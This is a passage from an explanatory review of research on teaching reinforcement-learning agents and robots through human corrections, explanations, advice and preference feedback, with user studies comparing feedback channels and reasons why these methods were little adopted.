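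These trials also don't show how well such robots perform over a working day. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence published results for π*0.6, a vision-language-action model that learns from demonstrations, operator takeovers and its own attempts. A second network estimates how likely each situation is to end in success, and the model learns to distinguish actions that improved the situation from those that didn't. The operator's corrections always count as improvements.

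Physical Intelligence reported that the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. This is better evidence of reliability than 20 or 100 test runs, but the results reflect corrections, practice and large-scale pretraining together, so they don't show how much the operators' corrections added.

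## Experiments with explanations and corrections in words

When an operator takes over from a robot, the recording shows what the operator did but not why. If someone steers a mug away from a coffee machine, the robot could learn to keep clear of the machine, or just to swerve at that point on the table. The person can clarify which lesson they meant with a few words of explanation.

### What "because of the rug" rules out

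Suppose the robot in the room moves right, onto the rug, and the lamp next to it lights both of the rug's squares. If the teacher says only "bad", at least four rules fit. If the teacher later says "good" when the robot moves right along the far wall, into the same column, two rules remain.

| Rule the robot might infer | Fits "bad" | Also fits the later "good" | Fits "bad, because of the rug" |
|---|---|---|---|
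| Don't move right | Yes | No | No |
| Keep out of the third column | Yes | No | No |
| Keep off brightly lit floor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep off the rug | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A robot that never moved right, or never entered the third column, could not reach the door. Avoiding lit floor works perfectly in this room, so no number of verdicts here will show that this rule is wrong. But if someone moves the lamp, the robot may walk across the rug. The explanation rules out all three wrong rules at once, and it helps more when more features could matter. If any combination of ten features might be the reason, there are 1,023 possibilities.

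In some experiments the agent had to learn from scratch what words such as "rug" refer to, while others used a model already pretrained on language. If pretraining had already provided most of what the model needed, less of its performance is due to the explanation itself.

### Explanations as a training target

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a situation much like the rug and the lamp. A simulated agent in a room with several objects earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. During training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agent couldn't tell from the reward which of these mattered. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture.

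Agents trained on reward alone tended to choose by colour. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning only one feature, such as shape, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although all the agents were trained with the same reward. This is good evidence of controllability, since the explanations determined what the agents did in situations that the reward left open. But each agent received explanations about only one feature, so the experiment doesn't show whether a teacher could later switch an agent from shape to texture.

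The explanations helped indirectly. One part of the agent's network processes and remembers the images, and separate outputs use the result to choose actions and to predict the explanation word by word. Training the agent to predict the words also changes the shared part. To predict explanations about shape, the network has to represent shapes well, and the output that chooses actions can then use the same information. The agent doesn't need explanations after training. Giving the agent explanations as an input, instead of training it to predict them, did not help, probably because an agent can easily ignore an input.

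In a harder version, the right object was unique in only one feature, which changed between attempts. Agents trained with explanations succeeded more than 90% of the time in a flat environment and a three-dimensional one. Agents trained without explanations learned part of the task in the flat environment and stayed near chance in the three-dimensional one. In another task, the agent had a wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture, and three trials to find out which feature earned the reward. Only agents trained with explanations learned to experiment with the wand and use the result in a fourth trial.

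Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether just any extra text would help. Explanations drawn at random from other rooms gave no benefit, and explanations that fitted the room but ignored the agent's behaviour helped much less than those that took it into account. The agents started with no knowledge of language, so the benefit must have come from the content of the explanations. However, the agents needed many repetitions of similar explanations, whereas a person can learn from one. A program generated the explanations during training, and a human teacher might not have the patience to give so many.

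### Marking what matters in an image

A teacher can also give a reason without words, by pointing. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built this into a method called EXPAND (Explanation Augmented Feedback):

1. Every few attempts, the agent shows the trainer a recording of a recent one.
2. The trainer judges actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the parts of the image that mattered.
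3. The system makes five copies of the image and blurs everything outside the boxes, by a different amount in each copy.
4. The agent learns from the verdict on the original and on the copies, with a penalty if its action values for them differ.

In the driving game Enduro, for example, the trainer might mark the lanes, the player's car and the cars ahead. If the agent has been relying on the scenery, its action values will change when the scenery is blurred, and the penalty will push it to rely on the road instead.

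The verdicts also affect the action values. An action marked "good" should have the highest value, and one marked "bad" should be at least 0.05 below the best alternative. If the agent values going right at 0.60 and the best alternative, going up, at 0.50, a "bad" for going right gives a penalty of 0.60 − (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.15. The agent also learns from the task's own reward.

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on five games. In Pong and in Pixel-Taxi, where a taxi has to deliver the right passenger, it learned a nearly optimal policy with 35% fewer environment steps. In a shortened version of Enduro, it needed 80,000 steps to score consistently above 60, compared with 120,000 for DQN-TAMER, which combines a deep version of TAMER with the task's reward. In Asterix, it beat both DQN-TAMER and a version of itself without the boxes. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than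 the version without the boxes. The agents asked for feedback at fixed intervals, so needing fewer steps also meant making fewer requests, although each answer contained more information.

In these experiments, trained agents supplied the verdicts and hand-written programs drew the boxes. People took part only in a test on Enduro, where three graduate students were the trainers. In 30 minutes they gave an average of 2,026 signals with boxes or 2,405 without, and the agents trained with boxes did significantly better. Explanations therefore saved the trainers' time as well as steps, but the evidence comes from one game and three runs per method. Software had already outlined the cars and lanes, so the trainers mostly had to remove irrelevant boxes. Marking images would take longer without a reliable object detector.

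Blurring whole images or cropping them at random did not help and made some results worse, so the improvement depended on knowing which parts of the image mattered. It also depended on the algorithm. When Guan and colleagues instead trained the agent's attention to match the boxes, the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games.

### Sentences about Mario's enemies

Written rules for reinforcement learners usually need exact conditions, such as the 8-metre radius in the soccer advice. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain how to play a Mario game. None gave a number for any distance, position or speed. They talked about objects and what to do with them, as in "jump on enemies".

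The researchers therefore designed object-focused advice, which links an object to an action and leaves the agent to learn when the advice applies. The agent follows the advice a set number of times, such as 25, for each position of the object relative to Mario. After that, it relies on the rewards it has received. One agent was advised to jump quickly to the right in response to Goombas, a type of enemy. It learned that this worked when the Goomba was a moderate distance to the right, and learned not to do it when the Goomba was directly overhead.

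Krening and colleagues used sentiment analysis software trained on film reviews to separate advice from warnings. It correctly classified only 56% of the sentences in people's free explanations. One problem was that people included dangers and reasons, so the software treated "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it" as a warning against jumping. The researchers then split each negative sentence into clauses and counted the sentence as advice if at least half of its clauses were not negative. This raised accuracy to 83%, and to 86% for answers to a more structured question.

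The software only sorted the sentences. The agents learned instead from a survey in which the same people chose an action for each object from a list. The survey also reminded people of things they had left out. Nobody gave advice about chasms, the leading cause of Mario's deaths, in the free explanations, but everyone did in the survey. The agents also could not use reasons. If someone said "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life", the method could use only "jump" and "enemy". The results are therefore evidence about simple advice, not explanations.

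After 400 trials, Mario fell into about 16% of chasms with the best advice and 34% without advice. One of the researchers also wrote adversarial advice, meant to earn as little reward as possible, such as standing still while an enemy approaches. Agents given this advice soon caught up with agents given none. Mediocre advice could be harder to overcome, because it earned some reward and fewer alternatives were clearly better.

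Warnings helped the agent deal with several objects at once. Suppose a person advises walking right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and warns against walking right into enemies. The agent initially values each piece of advice at +2,000 and each warning at −2,000, then adds them up. With a coin and an enemy on the right, walking right totals 0 and jumping right totals 2,000, so Mario jumps. Adding warnings roughly doubled the reward in the comparison Krening and colleagues report, which used one participant's advice about coins.

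### Learning to follow advice, then to do without it

Krening and colleagues had to define every object and action in advance. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, instead trained agents to interpret advice before using it to teach them new tasks:

1. On simple tasks, the agent receives advice such as a direction to move in, and a reward for following it.
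2. Once it follows this advice, the coach adds a more abstract kind, such as "open the blue door". The agent learns to produce the same actions from the abstract advice alone.
3. The coach uses advice to guide the agent through a new task.
4. A separate policy learns to imitate the successful attempts without receiving the advice.

Watkins and colleagues measured supervision in "advice units", counting each direction, demonstrated action or reward as one unit. In a set of simulated mazes, the best type of advice required an eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning. These totals include the units used to teach the agent to interpret advice. That teaching was worthwhile once the agent had four new mazes to learn.

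Part of this saving comes from how they counted. A point to aim for can guide the agent for many steps but counts as one unit, the same as a single action in a demonstration. They also counted each reward in reinforcement learning as one unit, as if a person had given it by hand. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge both problems and ran a small test in which researchers from their university taught agents for 30 minutes.

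In one condition, agents had to find a key and open a locked door. Those that learned from advice succeeded slightly less often on average than those that learned from demonstrations in the same time. Demonstrations had also been competitive on such tasks in simulation, so this doesn't contradict the maze results. In another task, steering a simulated four-legged robot, the researchers couldn't give demonstrations. Half an hour of advice worked about as well as reinforcement learning with 3,000 more units. Each condition had only two or three runs.

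A coach can teach less to an agent that misunderstands advice. The four-legged robot usually failed in the largest maze even with advice. In two smaller mazes, agents trained by reinforcement learning became nearly perfect after a million units, while agents that learned from advice stopped improving earlier. The confusion between the rug and the lamp can also arise while the agent is learning the words. If a door is always in front of the agent when the coach says "open the door", the agent can earn its reward by ignoring the advice and opening whatever is in front of it.

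### Correcting a pretrained robot with one sentence

A large pretrained model can skip much of this preparation because it already connects words with objects and movements. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a single sentence could correct a robot's behaviour without retraining the vision-language-action model that controls it. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a correction such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". The language model GPT-5 mini converts this into a direction, a size and a time window. The system adds a small movement to the robot's own actions during that window, and the robot does the rest by itself.

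This can change only how far or how hard the robot moves. The researchers ran two robot models on 90 simulated tasks and classified their failures to see how often that would be enough.

| Failure | Share of failing instructions, model 1 | Share, model 2 | Can this type of correction fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood a description such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% | No |
| Picked the wrong object | 25% | 22% | No |
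| Reached the right target, but with the wrong distance or force | 23% | 22% | Yes |
| Abandoned a later step | 5% | 7% | No |

In simulation, 65 of 139 failed attempts on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones succeeded when retried with a correction. The researchers did not test retries without a correction, so some of these might have succeeded anyway.

The results were better on a real robot whose base the researchers had moved. Corrections raised its success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 to 30 out of 30 attempts, and a second set of 30 gave the same result. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten attempts, so correcting the robot took far less of the teacher's time than supervising hours of training. The robot failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with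 or without a correction.

A correction can also disrupt attempts that would have succeeded. When Kwon and colleagues applied one to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it turned 5 of 9 failures into successes but made 8 of 41 successes fail. The robot retains nothing from a correction, so someone has to write another for each new task or change in its surroundings. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, and other people might not judge distances and timing as well.

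### How far corrections transferred

In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program to control a robot. When the robot fails, a person might say "grasp the cup from the top", and the model revises the program. It also saves the lesson as a written rule or a piece of code, which it can read before writing programs for later tasks.

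Six people taught the robot to place a cup upright on a table. The researchers then asked it to place a box upright on a shelf. Without the lessons saved from the cup task, the robot failed for all six participants. With each participant's own saved lessons and no further corrections, it succeeded for four. When participants could also correct the robot during the box task, the saved lessons reduced its average number of requests for help from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial. The two tasks were quite similar, so this is evidence only of transfer between related tasks. The robot failed the box task for two of the three participants who had given just one correction on the cup task, so a few more corrections may be necessary.

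In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the operator gives a reason for each takeover, such as keeping the mug upright. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, uses the recording and the reason to write a rule that specifies when the correction applies and a cost that measures how badly a movement violates the correction. The system checks that the cost was higher before the takeover than during it, and sends the rule back for revision if it wasn't. Later, when the rule applies, the robot considers several possible movements and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost.

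On a simulated task with a coffee mug, this method reached 84% success with 8 corrections, while a version of HG-DAgger reached 28% with more corrections. Across three simulated tasks, HG-DAgger improved the robot's behaviour in the situations where the operator had corrected it, but not with new object positions or in new scenes. Bahety and colleagues' method improved the robot's behaviour in all three conditions. On real robots, with three to six corrections per task, the average share of each task completed rose from 35.1% to 61.0%.

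The spoken reason may have made the corrections easier to transfer, but the method had other advantages over HG-DAgger. It used a vision-language model to find the relevant objects in each new scene, and in simulation it could use the simulator to predict the result of each movement. Bahety and colleagues did not test a version without the spoken reason, so the experiment can't show how much the reason contributed.

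Words can also clarify a push, such as one that moves a robot's arm away from a laptop. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines the push with a remark about it to infer which features the person cares about. In simulation and a user study, this consistently worked better than learning from pushes alone. It still relies on features defined in advance.

Even a correction that the robot understands may not cover later situations. In the user study for *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections to teach a robot preferences such as avoiding electronics when carrying coffee. A correction could fix the robot's behaviour immediately, but a change to the scene could then reveal another misunderstanding. One response is to collect corrections from many people. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) describes a shared "skillbook"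 that combines comments from 20 participants, seven of whom had no experience with robots.

### The person's contribution and the model's

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same language model interpreted corrections either from an expert, who gave up to five per task, or from a vision-language model that watched the robot. Comparing the two provides some evidence of how much the person contributed. The table shows the number of successes in ten attempts at each task.

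| Task | Corrections from a model | Corrections from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a plate | 80% | 80% |
| Put a block in a basket | 70% | 70% |
| Fold a cloth into a triangle | 70% | 80% |
| Put a baseball in a bucket | 40% | 100% |
| Close a drawer | 40% | 90% |
| Put an apple and bread in a bowl | 0% | 80% |
| Take bread from a cluttered box | 0% | 70% |
| Uncover a banana and put it on a plate | 0% | 80% |

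The averages are 38% and 81%. The ability to interpret corrections was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come mainly from what the corrections contained. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could see problems that the cameras and sensors did not detect, such as the gripper releasing an object too far above a surface. On three tasks, the model's corrections worked about as well as a person's.

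Kwon and colleagues found an even larger difference. GPT-5 mini watched the same failures and wrote the same type of correction, but rescued none of them in up to ten attempts. It is a small model, and they gave it only a simple prompt, so stronger models might do better. However, Kwon and colleagues cite tests in which the much newer GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot directly, often seemed to understand the task but misjudged heights, angles and timing, which these corrections have to get right.

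Both comparisons show the value of a person's observations, but most of the corrections were instructions without a reason. One of Chen and colleagues' examples includes a reason: "close the gripper slowly so the baseball doesn't slip". A model that has already learned that baseballs can slip might do just as well with "close the gripper slowly". To find out, researchers would have to give the same model both versions and test it on other smooth objects, which neither group did.

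## User studies comparing kinds of feedback

Someone who sees a robot about to drop a baseball could press "bad", tell it to close its gripper more slowly, or take over the controls. Most experiments compare one of these kinds of feedback with learning without a teacher, or with another algorithm. A few researchers have instead asked the same people, or similar groups, to give different kinds of feedback, and recorded how people experienced the teaching.

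### Three ways to teach a robot to catch bugs

Halit Bener Suay and Sonia Chernova had 31 people teach a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to clear motorised toy bugs off a table. Suay (2016) describes the study in a doctoral dissertation. The robot could pick up a bug with a magnet, sweep one towards the pick-up point, or wait, and it had to learn which action suited each position of the nearest bug. Each person spent ten minutes with each of three methods, in varying order:

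- Interactive reinforcement learning: the teacher rewards or punishes the last action, and can narrow down the choices for the next one.
- Behavior Networks: the teacher moves the robot's arms through the task, and the robot infers which events must come before each action.
- Confidence-Based Autonomy: the robot asks for help when it is unsure, and the teacher names the right action or corrects the last one.

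Participants taught picking up and sweeping most accurately with Confidence-Based Autonomy. With interactive reinforcement learning, even the best robot learned the right action for only about 22% of positions. No participant taught sweeping successfully with Behavior Networks, although an expert who understood the method needed two demonstrations for the whole task.

The algorithms also differed, so these results don't show that naming actions is generally better than rewarding them. Confidence-Based Autonomy generalised each example to nearby positions, while the reinforcement learner had to learn about each of 100 squares separately. Each pick-up took about 9 seconds, which left time for at most 66. Many participants saw no progress until the end, and some stopped giving rewards. Yet interactive reinforcement learning was based on the most accurate assumptions about people, who rewarded,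 punished and guided the robot much as the algorithm's designers expected. With Confidence-Based Autonomy, several people corrected the robot too late, so it linked their corrections to the wrong positions.

The accuracy score is also flawed because a robot that never moved would score 77.1%, the share of positions in which waiting was correct. Some robots taught with Behavior Networks got exactly that score, and their teachers were not satisfied with them. For Behavior Networks, accuracy and satisfaction had a correlation of −0.35, probably because people judged the robot by how many bugs it picked up. The correlation was 0.16 for interactive reinforcement learning and 0.39 for Confidence-Based Autonomy.

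Knowing how the learner works made a large difference, since the researchers could teach the task with all three methods in ten minutes. In an earlier trial with Suay as the only teacher, adding guidance to rewards cut the average training time for a sorting task from 55 minutes to 31, with three runs per condition.

### Suggesting an action or judging one

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared evaluative and informative advice on Mountain Car. Ten students pressed keys to agree or disagree with the car's last action, and ten others pressed keys to send it left or right. None had experience with machine learning, and the researchers explained the best solution to all of them beforehand. Each student taught one agent for one episode, and could stop when they thought it had learned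 or when they got tired of teaching.

Students who suggested actions were almost twice as accurate as the other group. They also gave advice on more than twice as many steps, though most students in both groups were content with the time they had spent. Richer signals can't explain the difference, because each key press carried at most 1 bit in both groups.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay explains much of the gap in accuracy. The best action in Mountain Car changes only when the car turns round, so the advice "left" is usually still correct if it arrives one step late. A "good" that arrives late applies to a later action, which may be wrong. TAMER and COACH allow for such delays, so the gap might be smaller with them. The accuracy measure also counts any praise for a suboptimal action as a mistake, although people in the virtual-dog experiment praised such actions when they were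 an improvement.

The sample was small, and the researchers counted p-values up to 0.1146 as significant, which is the p-value of the weakest result they accepted. By the usual standard of 0.05, the differences in accuracy and in the number of advised steps are significant, but not those in the share of steps with advice or in how well the agent seemed to follow it.

Samantha Krening and Karen Feigh compared how well the two kinds of agent learned, which Bignold and colleagues had not done. Their 24 participants were not experts in machine learning, and included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. Each participant trained two agents by voice, for as long as they liked, to carry an injured person to the exit in a simple game without touching radiation. One agent learned from praise and criticism through Policy Shaping, the approach behind Advise. The other used a method that *Newtonian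 Action Advice* (2018) introduces, in which an agent told "right", for example, keeps moving right for several steps, then goes back to making its own decisions.

Participants found the agent that took directions less frustrating, clearer, more responsive and more intelligent, and all these differences were significant. It also earned more reward after less training time, while the amount of input did not differ significantly. *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) quotes one participant who "felt powerless to direct future actions" when they could only criticise.

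### The same four words with four learners

Because the two agents differed in both channel and algorithm, Feigh and Krening ran a second study in which only the algorithm changed. Another 24 people without machine learning experience taught four agents using the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". All four agents used Q-learning, but they responded to instructions differently:

- One followed each instruction for a single step.
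- One followed it for five steps.
- One decided by chance whether to follow it, over five steps.
- One waited two seconds, then followed it for five steps.

People found the agent that obeyed for five steps the least frustrating and the one that obeyed after a delay the most frustrating. They also rated the delayed agent the least intelligent, although it eventually did what they said. The five-step agent earned more reward than the delayed agent and the one that obeyed by chance, and it needed less time and less input.

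Following advice only some of the time protects the agent from bad advice. But it can frustrate a teacher whose advice is good, because the agent seems to ignore instructions for no reason. Simulated teachers don't get frustrated, so experiments that use them can't detect this problem.

A simulated teacher could have led the researchers to reject the design that people liked best. When a program gave advice on 20% of steps, the five-step agent started well but ended with less reward than the single-step agent. It kept following old instructions into walls, and the program rarely corrected it. *Newtonian Action Advice* points out that a person would quickly have corrected it.

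### The effort behind each answer

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured the effort of four kinds of teaching in a larger study with 144 participants. Half worked with a simulated lunar lander and half with captions for photographs. Everyone answered five questions of each kind, then ranked the four kinds by preference. The researchers use "categorizing" to mean ordinary evaluative feedback and "evaluating" to mean marking the part that mattered.

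| Kind of teaching | Lunar lander | Captions | Preference rank, lander | Preference rank, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander | Type a caption | 1 | 3 |
| Categorizing | Thumbs up or down for one flight | Thumbs up or down for one caption | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two flights | Pick the better of two captions | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a flight | Mark the part of the photo that best supports a caption | 4 | 4 |

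In both tasks, marking the important part took the longest, and people rated it the most frustrating and mentally demanding. This could be a drawback for methods that rely on explanations, such as EXPAND, although software can do part of the marking. The study didn't test corrections, which it places in the same category as marking.

The study's second measure of effort was how quickly participants pressed a key when a circle on the screen turned pink. People react more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention. By this measure, flying the lander was harder than giving a thumbs up or down, yet people liked flying best. In the caption task, the two measures disagreed about which channel was the most work, because people reacted fastest while marking photos, which they had rated the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slow tasks may have given people more opportunities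 to respond to the circle. No agent learned from the answers, so the study can't show which channel teaches an agent the most for the effort.

### Counting minutes instead of signals

Choosing between two flights took longer than flying the lander or judging one flight. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface meant to speed up such comparisons. It arranges recordings of an agent's behaviour by similarity. The teacher can explore them and compare one group with another, which produces several preferences at once.

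Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each interface.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |

The average reward was 60.9% higher with groups, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. Groups gave the better agent in seven of the ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, a result at least that favourable to groups would happen about 17% of the time. Nine of the ten experts felt they had more control with groups, but they found that interface harder to use.

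On average, the experts gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time with groups than with pairs, so groups can take less time even when the agent needs more preferences. Suppose a teacher gives 10 preferences a minute with pairs and 18.7 with groups, and an agent needs 400 preferences from pairs or 600 from groups to learn a task. Pairs would take 40 minutes and groups about 32. Groups save time as long as the agent needs less than 1.87 times as many preferences from groups as from pairs.

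The simulations showed a similar reversal. When a program chose which groups to compare, the simulated teacher gave about three times as many preferences as with pairs, and the agents did better on average, though not significantly. With the same number of preferences, agents trained with groups did significantly worse than those trained with pairs. Agents did best on average in both tests when the simulated teacher chose the groups itself, but it used the true rewards to choose them, which a person couldn't do.

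### Whether people can tell that their teaching helped

Teachers can waste many minutes if they don't notice that an agent is getting worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people notice this, using data from 280 participants. Each participant watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small board, and corrected its actions. Five times, the system proposed whichever of several pretrained policies agreed best with the corrections.

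One group had to accept every new policy without seeing it in action. In this group, 74% of the changes improved the agent's score on the board the person had just corrected, but only 65% improved its average score across 18 boards. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One group watched them on the board just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

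The researchers had warned everyone that a change could make the agent worse. But when the new policy was no better overall, people who saw the same board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who saw the board that showed the greatest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. They also ended up with better agents on average than people who had to accept every change (9.77 points against 8.11).

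Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, even though one group saw more useful demonstrations. People who saw the same board gave higher ratings for how well the demonstration showed the effect of their feedback. An interface designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might therefore choose the version that makes harmful changes harder to notice.

The best demonstrations may be difficult to reproduce outside the experiment, because the system used the task's exact scoring rule to find the board with the greatest difference. A robot that is still learning what its owner wants has no such rule, so it would have to choose demonstrations by another measure, such as how differently the two policies behave.

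### Control after the first lesson

These studies provide little evidence about whether teachers can teach an agent a behaviour of their own choosing, because the researchers set the goals. Kompatscher and colleagues taught the one-legged robot a double backflip, for which no reward function existed, in 34 minutes. In a simulation for *Newtonian Action Advice*, two instructions sent the agent along the shortest route past the radiation, while four sent it along a slightly longer and safer one. Both examples of control are encouraging, but the developers of each method chose the behaviour and gave the feedback or instructions themselves.

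The simple tasks also favour suggestions over verdicts, because the right action is usually easy to see. The students in Bignold and colleagues' experiment even knew the best solution in advance. A teacher who didn't know the solution might have more control with verdicts.

When a study has few participants, it is hard to tell whether differences in results come from the feedback channel or from the teachers. The best and worst TAMER trainers got very different results with the same algorithm, so a few unusually good teachers in a group of ten could make a channel look better than it is. Having every participant try every channel reduces this problem, but it doesn't show which channels would work for less capable teachers.

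People typically spent about four minutes on each agent in Feigh and Krening's second study, and ten on each method in Suay's. Nobody came back another day to replace what they had taught, so these studies don't show whether a kind of feedback that works well for first teaching an agent also works well for changing its behavior later.

Only Solomon and colleagues measured how repeated corrections affected behaviour in situations other than the one being corrected. The difference between 74% and 65% suggests that some changes improved behaviour on the corrected board but worsened it on others. But their system replaced the whole policy after each correction, so the side effects could be larger or smaller in an agent that learns gradually.

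## Evidence on why these methods were little used

In their 2021 survey of the alternatives, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues named reward functions and demonstrations as the most common ways to tell a learning agent what to do. They covered five less direct kinds of guidance: evaluative feedback, preferences, high-level goals, demonstrations without recorded actions, and attention. The five did not include written rules or spoken explanations.

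### How small the field was

Researchers were interested in these methods, and Poole and Lee list four earlier reviews, published between 2019 and 2021, that cover feedback from people. Applications were much rarer. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, cite only seven works in which a person interactively helped a real robot hand learn to handle objects, and not all of those produced a general policy. They conclude that the approach has "yet to gain widespread traction" in dexterous manipulation. Their count covers one branch of robotics and leaves out systems with simpler grippers, such as HIL-SERL.

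Two early projects aimed at uses outside the usual test games, but both were research projects, not products. Around 2000, Charles Isbell and colleagues let users of LambdaMOO, an online text world, reward and punish a chat agent named Cobot. Over five months, 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, and it learned the preferences of some of them. Each user gave about 12 signals on average, as many as a Deep TAMER trainer would give in 11 seconds. In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues used a person's feedback to train the controller of a simulated prosthetic arm that responds to electrical signals from muscles. Feedback suits such a device because only the wearer knows which movement they intended.

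The reviews describe methods but don't show why engineers chose something else, so any explanation has to rest on indirect evidence. That evidence consists of reasons researchers gave when they introduced a new method and experiments that measured an obstacle but not its effect on adoption.

### Human attention and cheap simulation

Researchers often train an agent on an Atari game for 200 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 926 hours of play, which would take a person 23 weeks to watch at 40 hours a week. Welte and Rayyes describe a group that trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, using over 900 parallel workers to collect the equivalent of 13,000 years of experience over several months.

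Several researchers say they abandoned live feedback because it demands too much of people's time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) calls using a person's feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive" when an agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. It points out that the COACH robot and the simulated prosthetic arm learned only while a trainer was giving feedback. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) likewise objects that TAMER and Deep TAMER needed frequent intervention, while human attention is scarce. Both papers introduce methods that need less feedback, so the researchers had a reason to stress this problem.

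An experiment by Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggests that constant attention from a teacher may be unnecessary. A simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube, with help from a program that could supply the right action. Without help, the arm succeeded 61% of the time. With help throughout training, it succeeded every time. It also succeeded every time with about half as many requests for help, whether it made them at random or only when progress stalled.

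Human time was also affordable once researchers needed less of it. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and five hours of a person's judgements cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The main problem was therefore that a person had to be present throughout training, a requirement their method avoided.

Cheap simulation does not fully explain why human teaching was rare. Contact between robot fingers and objects is hard to simulate accurately, yet Welte and Rayyes found few examples of human teaching in this area. Most researchers there still trained in simulation because it was cheaper and safer. Those who used human help on real robot hands could rely on demonstrations, which don't require anyone to supervise the training. In one study that Welte and Rayyes cite, 20 demonstrations cut the training time from 4–7 hours to 2–3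 hours.

### Early gains that faded

A head start matters little if the agent can practise easily and without limit. TAMER's Tetris agents learned much faster than their competitors but stopped improving at a tiny fraction of the best final score, so someone who only wants the best possible Tetris player doesn't need a human trainer. Researchers measured this directly, but only on a task that a program could both simulate and score.

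But human feedback does not have to limit an agent's final performance. By 2010, Knox and Stone had shown in Mountain Car that an agent could combine a person's approval with the task's reward, keep the early gain and end up performing better than with either alone. This method was available before deep reinforcement learning became popular, yet learning from human feedback remained little used. The fading of early gains also can't explain why people didn't use these methods for tasks without a reward function, since an agent left to train alone on such a task has no reward to maximise, however long it runs.

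### Machines that could not understand people

Written advice was hard to convert into a form the agent could use. Kuhlmann and colleagues' program got most new English sentences about soccer at least partly wrong, and Krening and colleagues' software often misclassified people's explanations of Mario. Even when a rule was in the right format, an expert had to define its terms using the agent's sensors.

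The timing supports this explanation. Most robot studies that let people type or speak corrections in their own words appeared after pretrained language models had become widely available. But the difficulty of understanding language can't explain why methods based on key presses, such as TAMER and COACH, remained rare, because they don't require the agent to understand language.

Hand-built features are a more plausible obstacle for those methods, since the original versions of TAMER and COACH both depended on them. Deep TAMER and Deep COACH removed much of the work of building features between 2017 and 2019, but live feedback still did not become common, so features were probably one of several obstacles.

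### Results that were hard to compare

Poole and Lee describe the field of interactive reinforcement learning as "rather chaotic" and say its terminology is part of the problem. The experiments were also hard to compare. Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, one of COACH's designers taught a TurtleBot, and a program supplied the labels for Advise in Pac-Man. An engineer with a different task could not tell from these results which method to choose.

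The problem persists in newer work. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H tested their method on one simple task with a simulated teacher, and asking for help at random worked just as well. They suggest their method would have a greater advantage on harder tasks, but haven't tested this.

Christiano and colleagues' approach, however, spread despite weak evidence from people. They ran each task only once with human feedback. Members of the team supplied the feedback for two of the standard robot tasks and for all the behaviours that had no existing reward function. But they used simulated robots and Atari games that other groups already knew, and compared their agents with agents that had the true reward. Shared tasks may therefore have mattered more to its spread than the number of teachers, although a single success can't establish this.

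### Ideas that spread under another name

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it or write a reward function. Their system does three things at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to collect more predicted reward.
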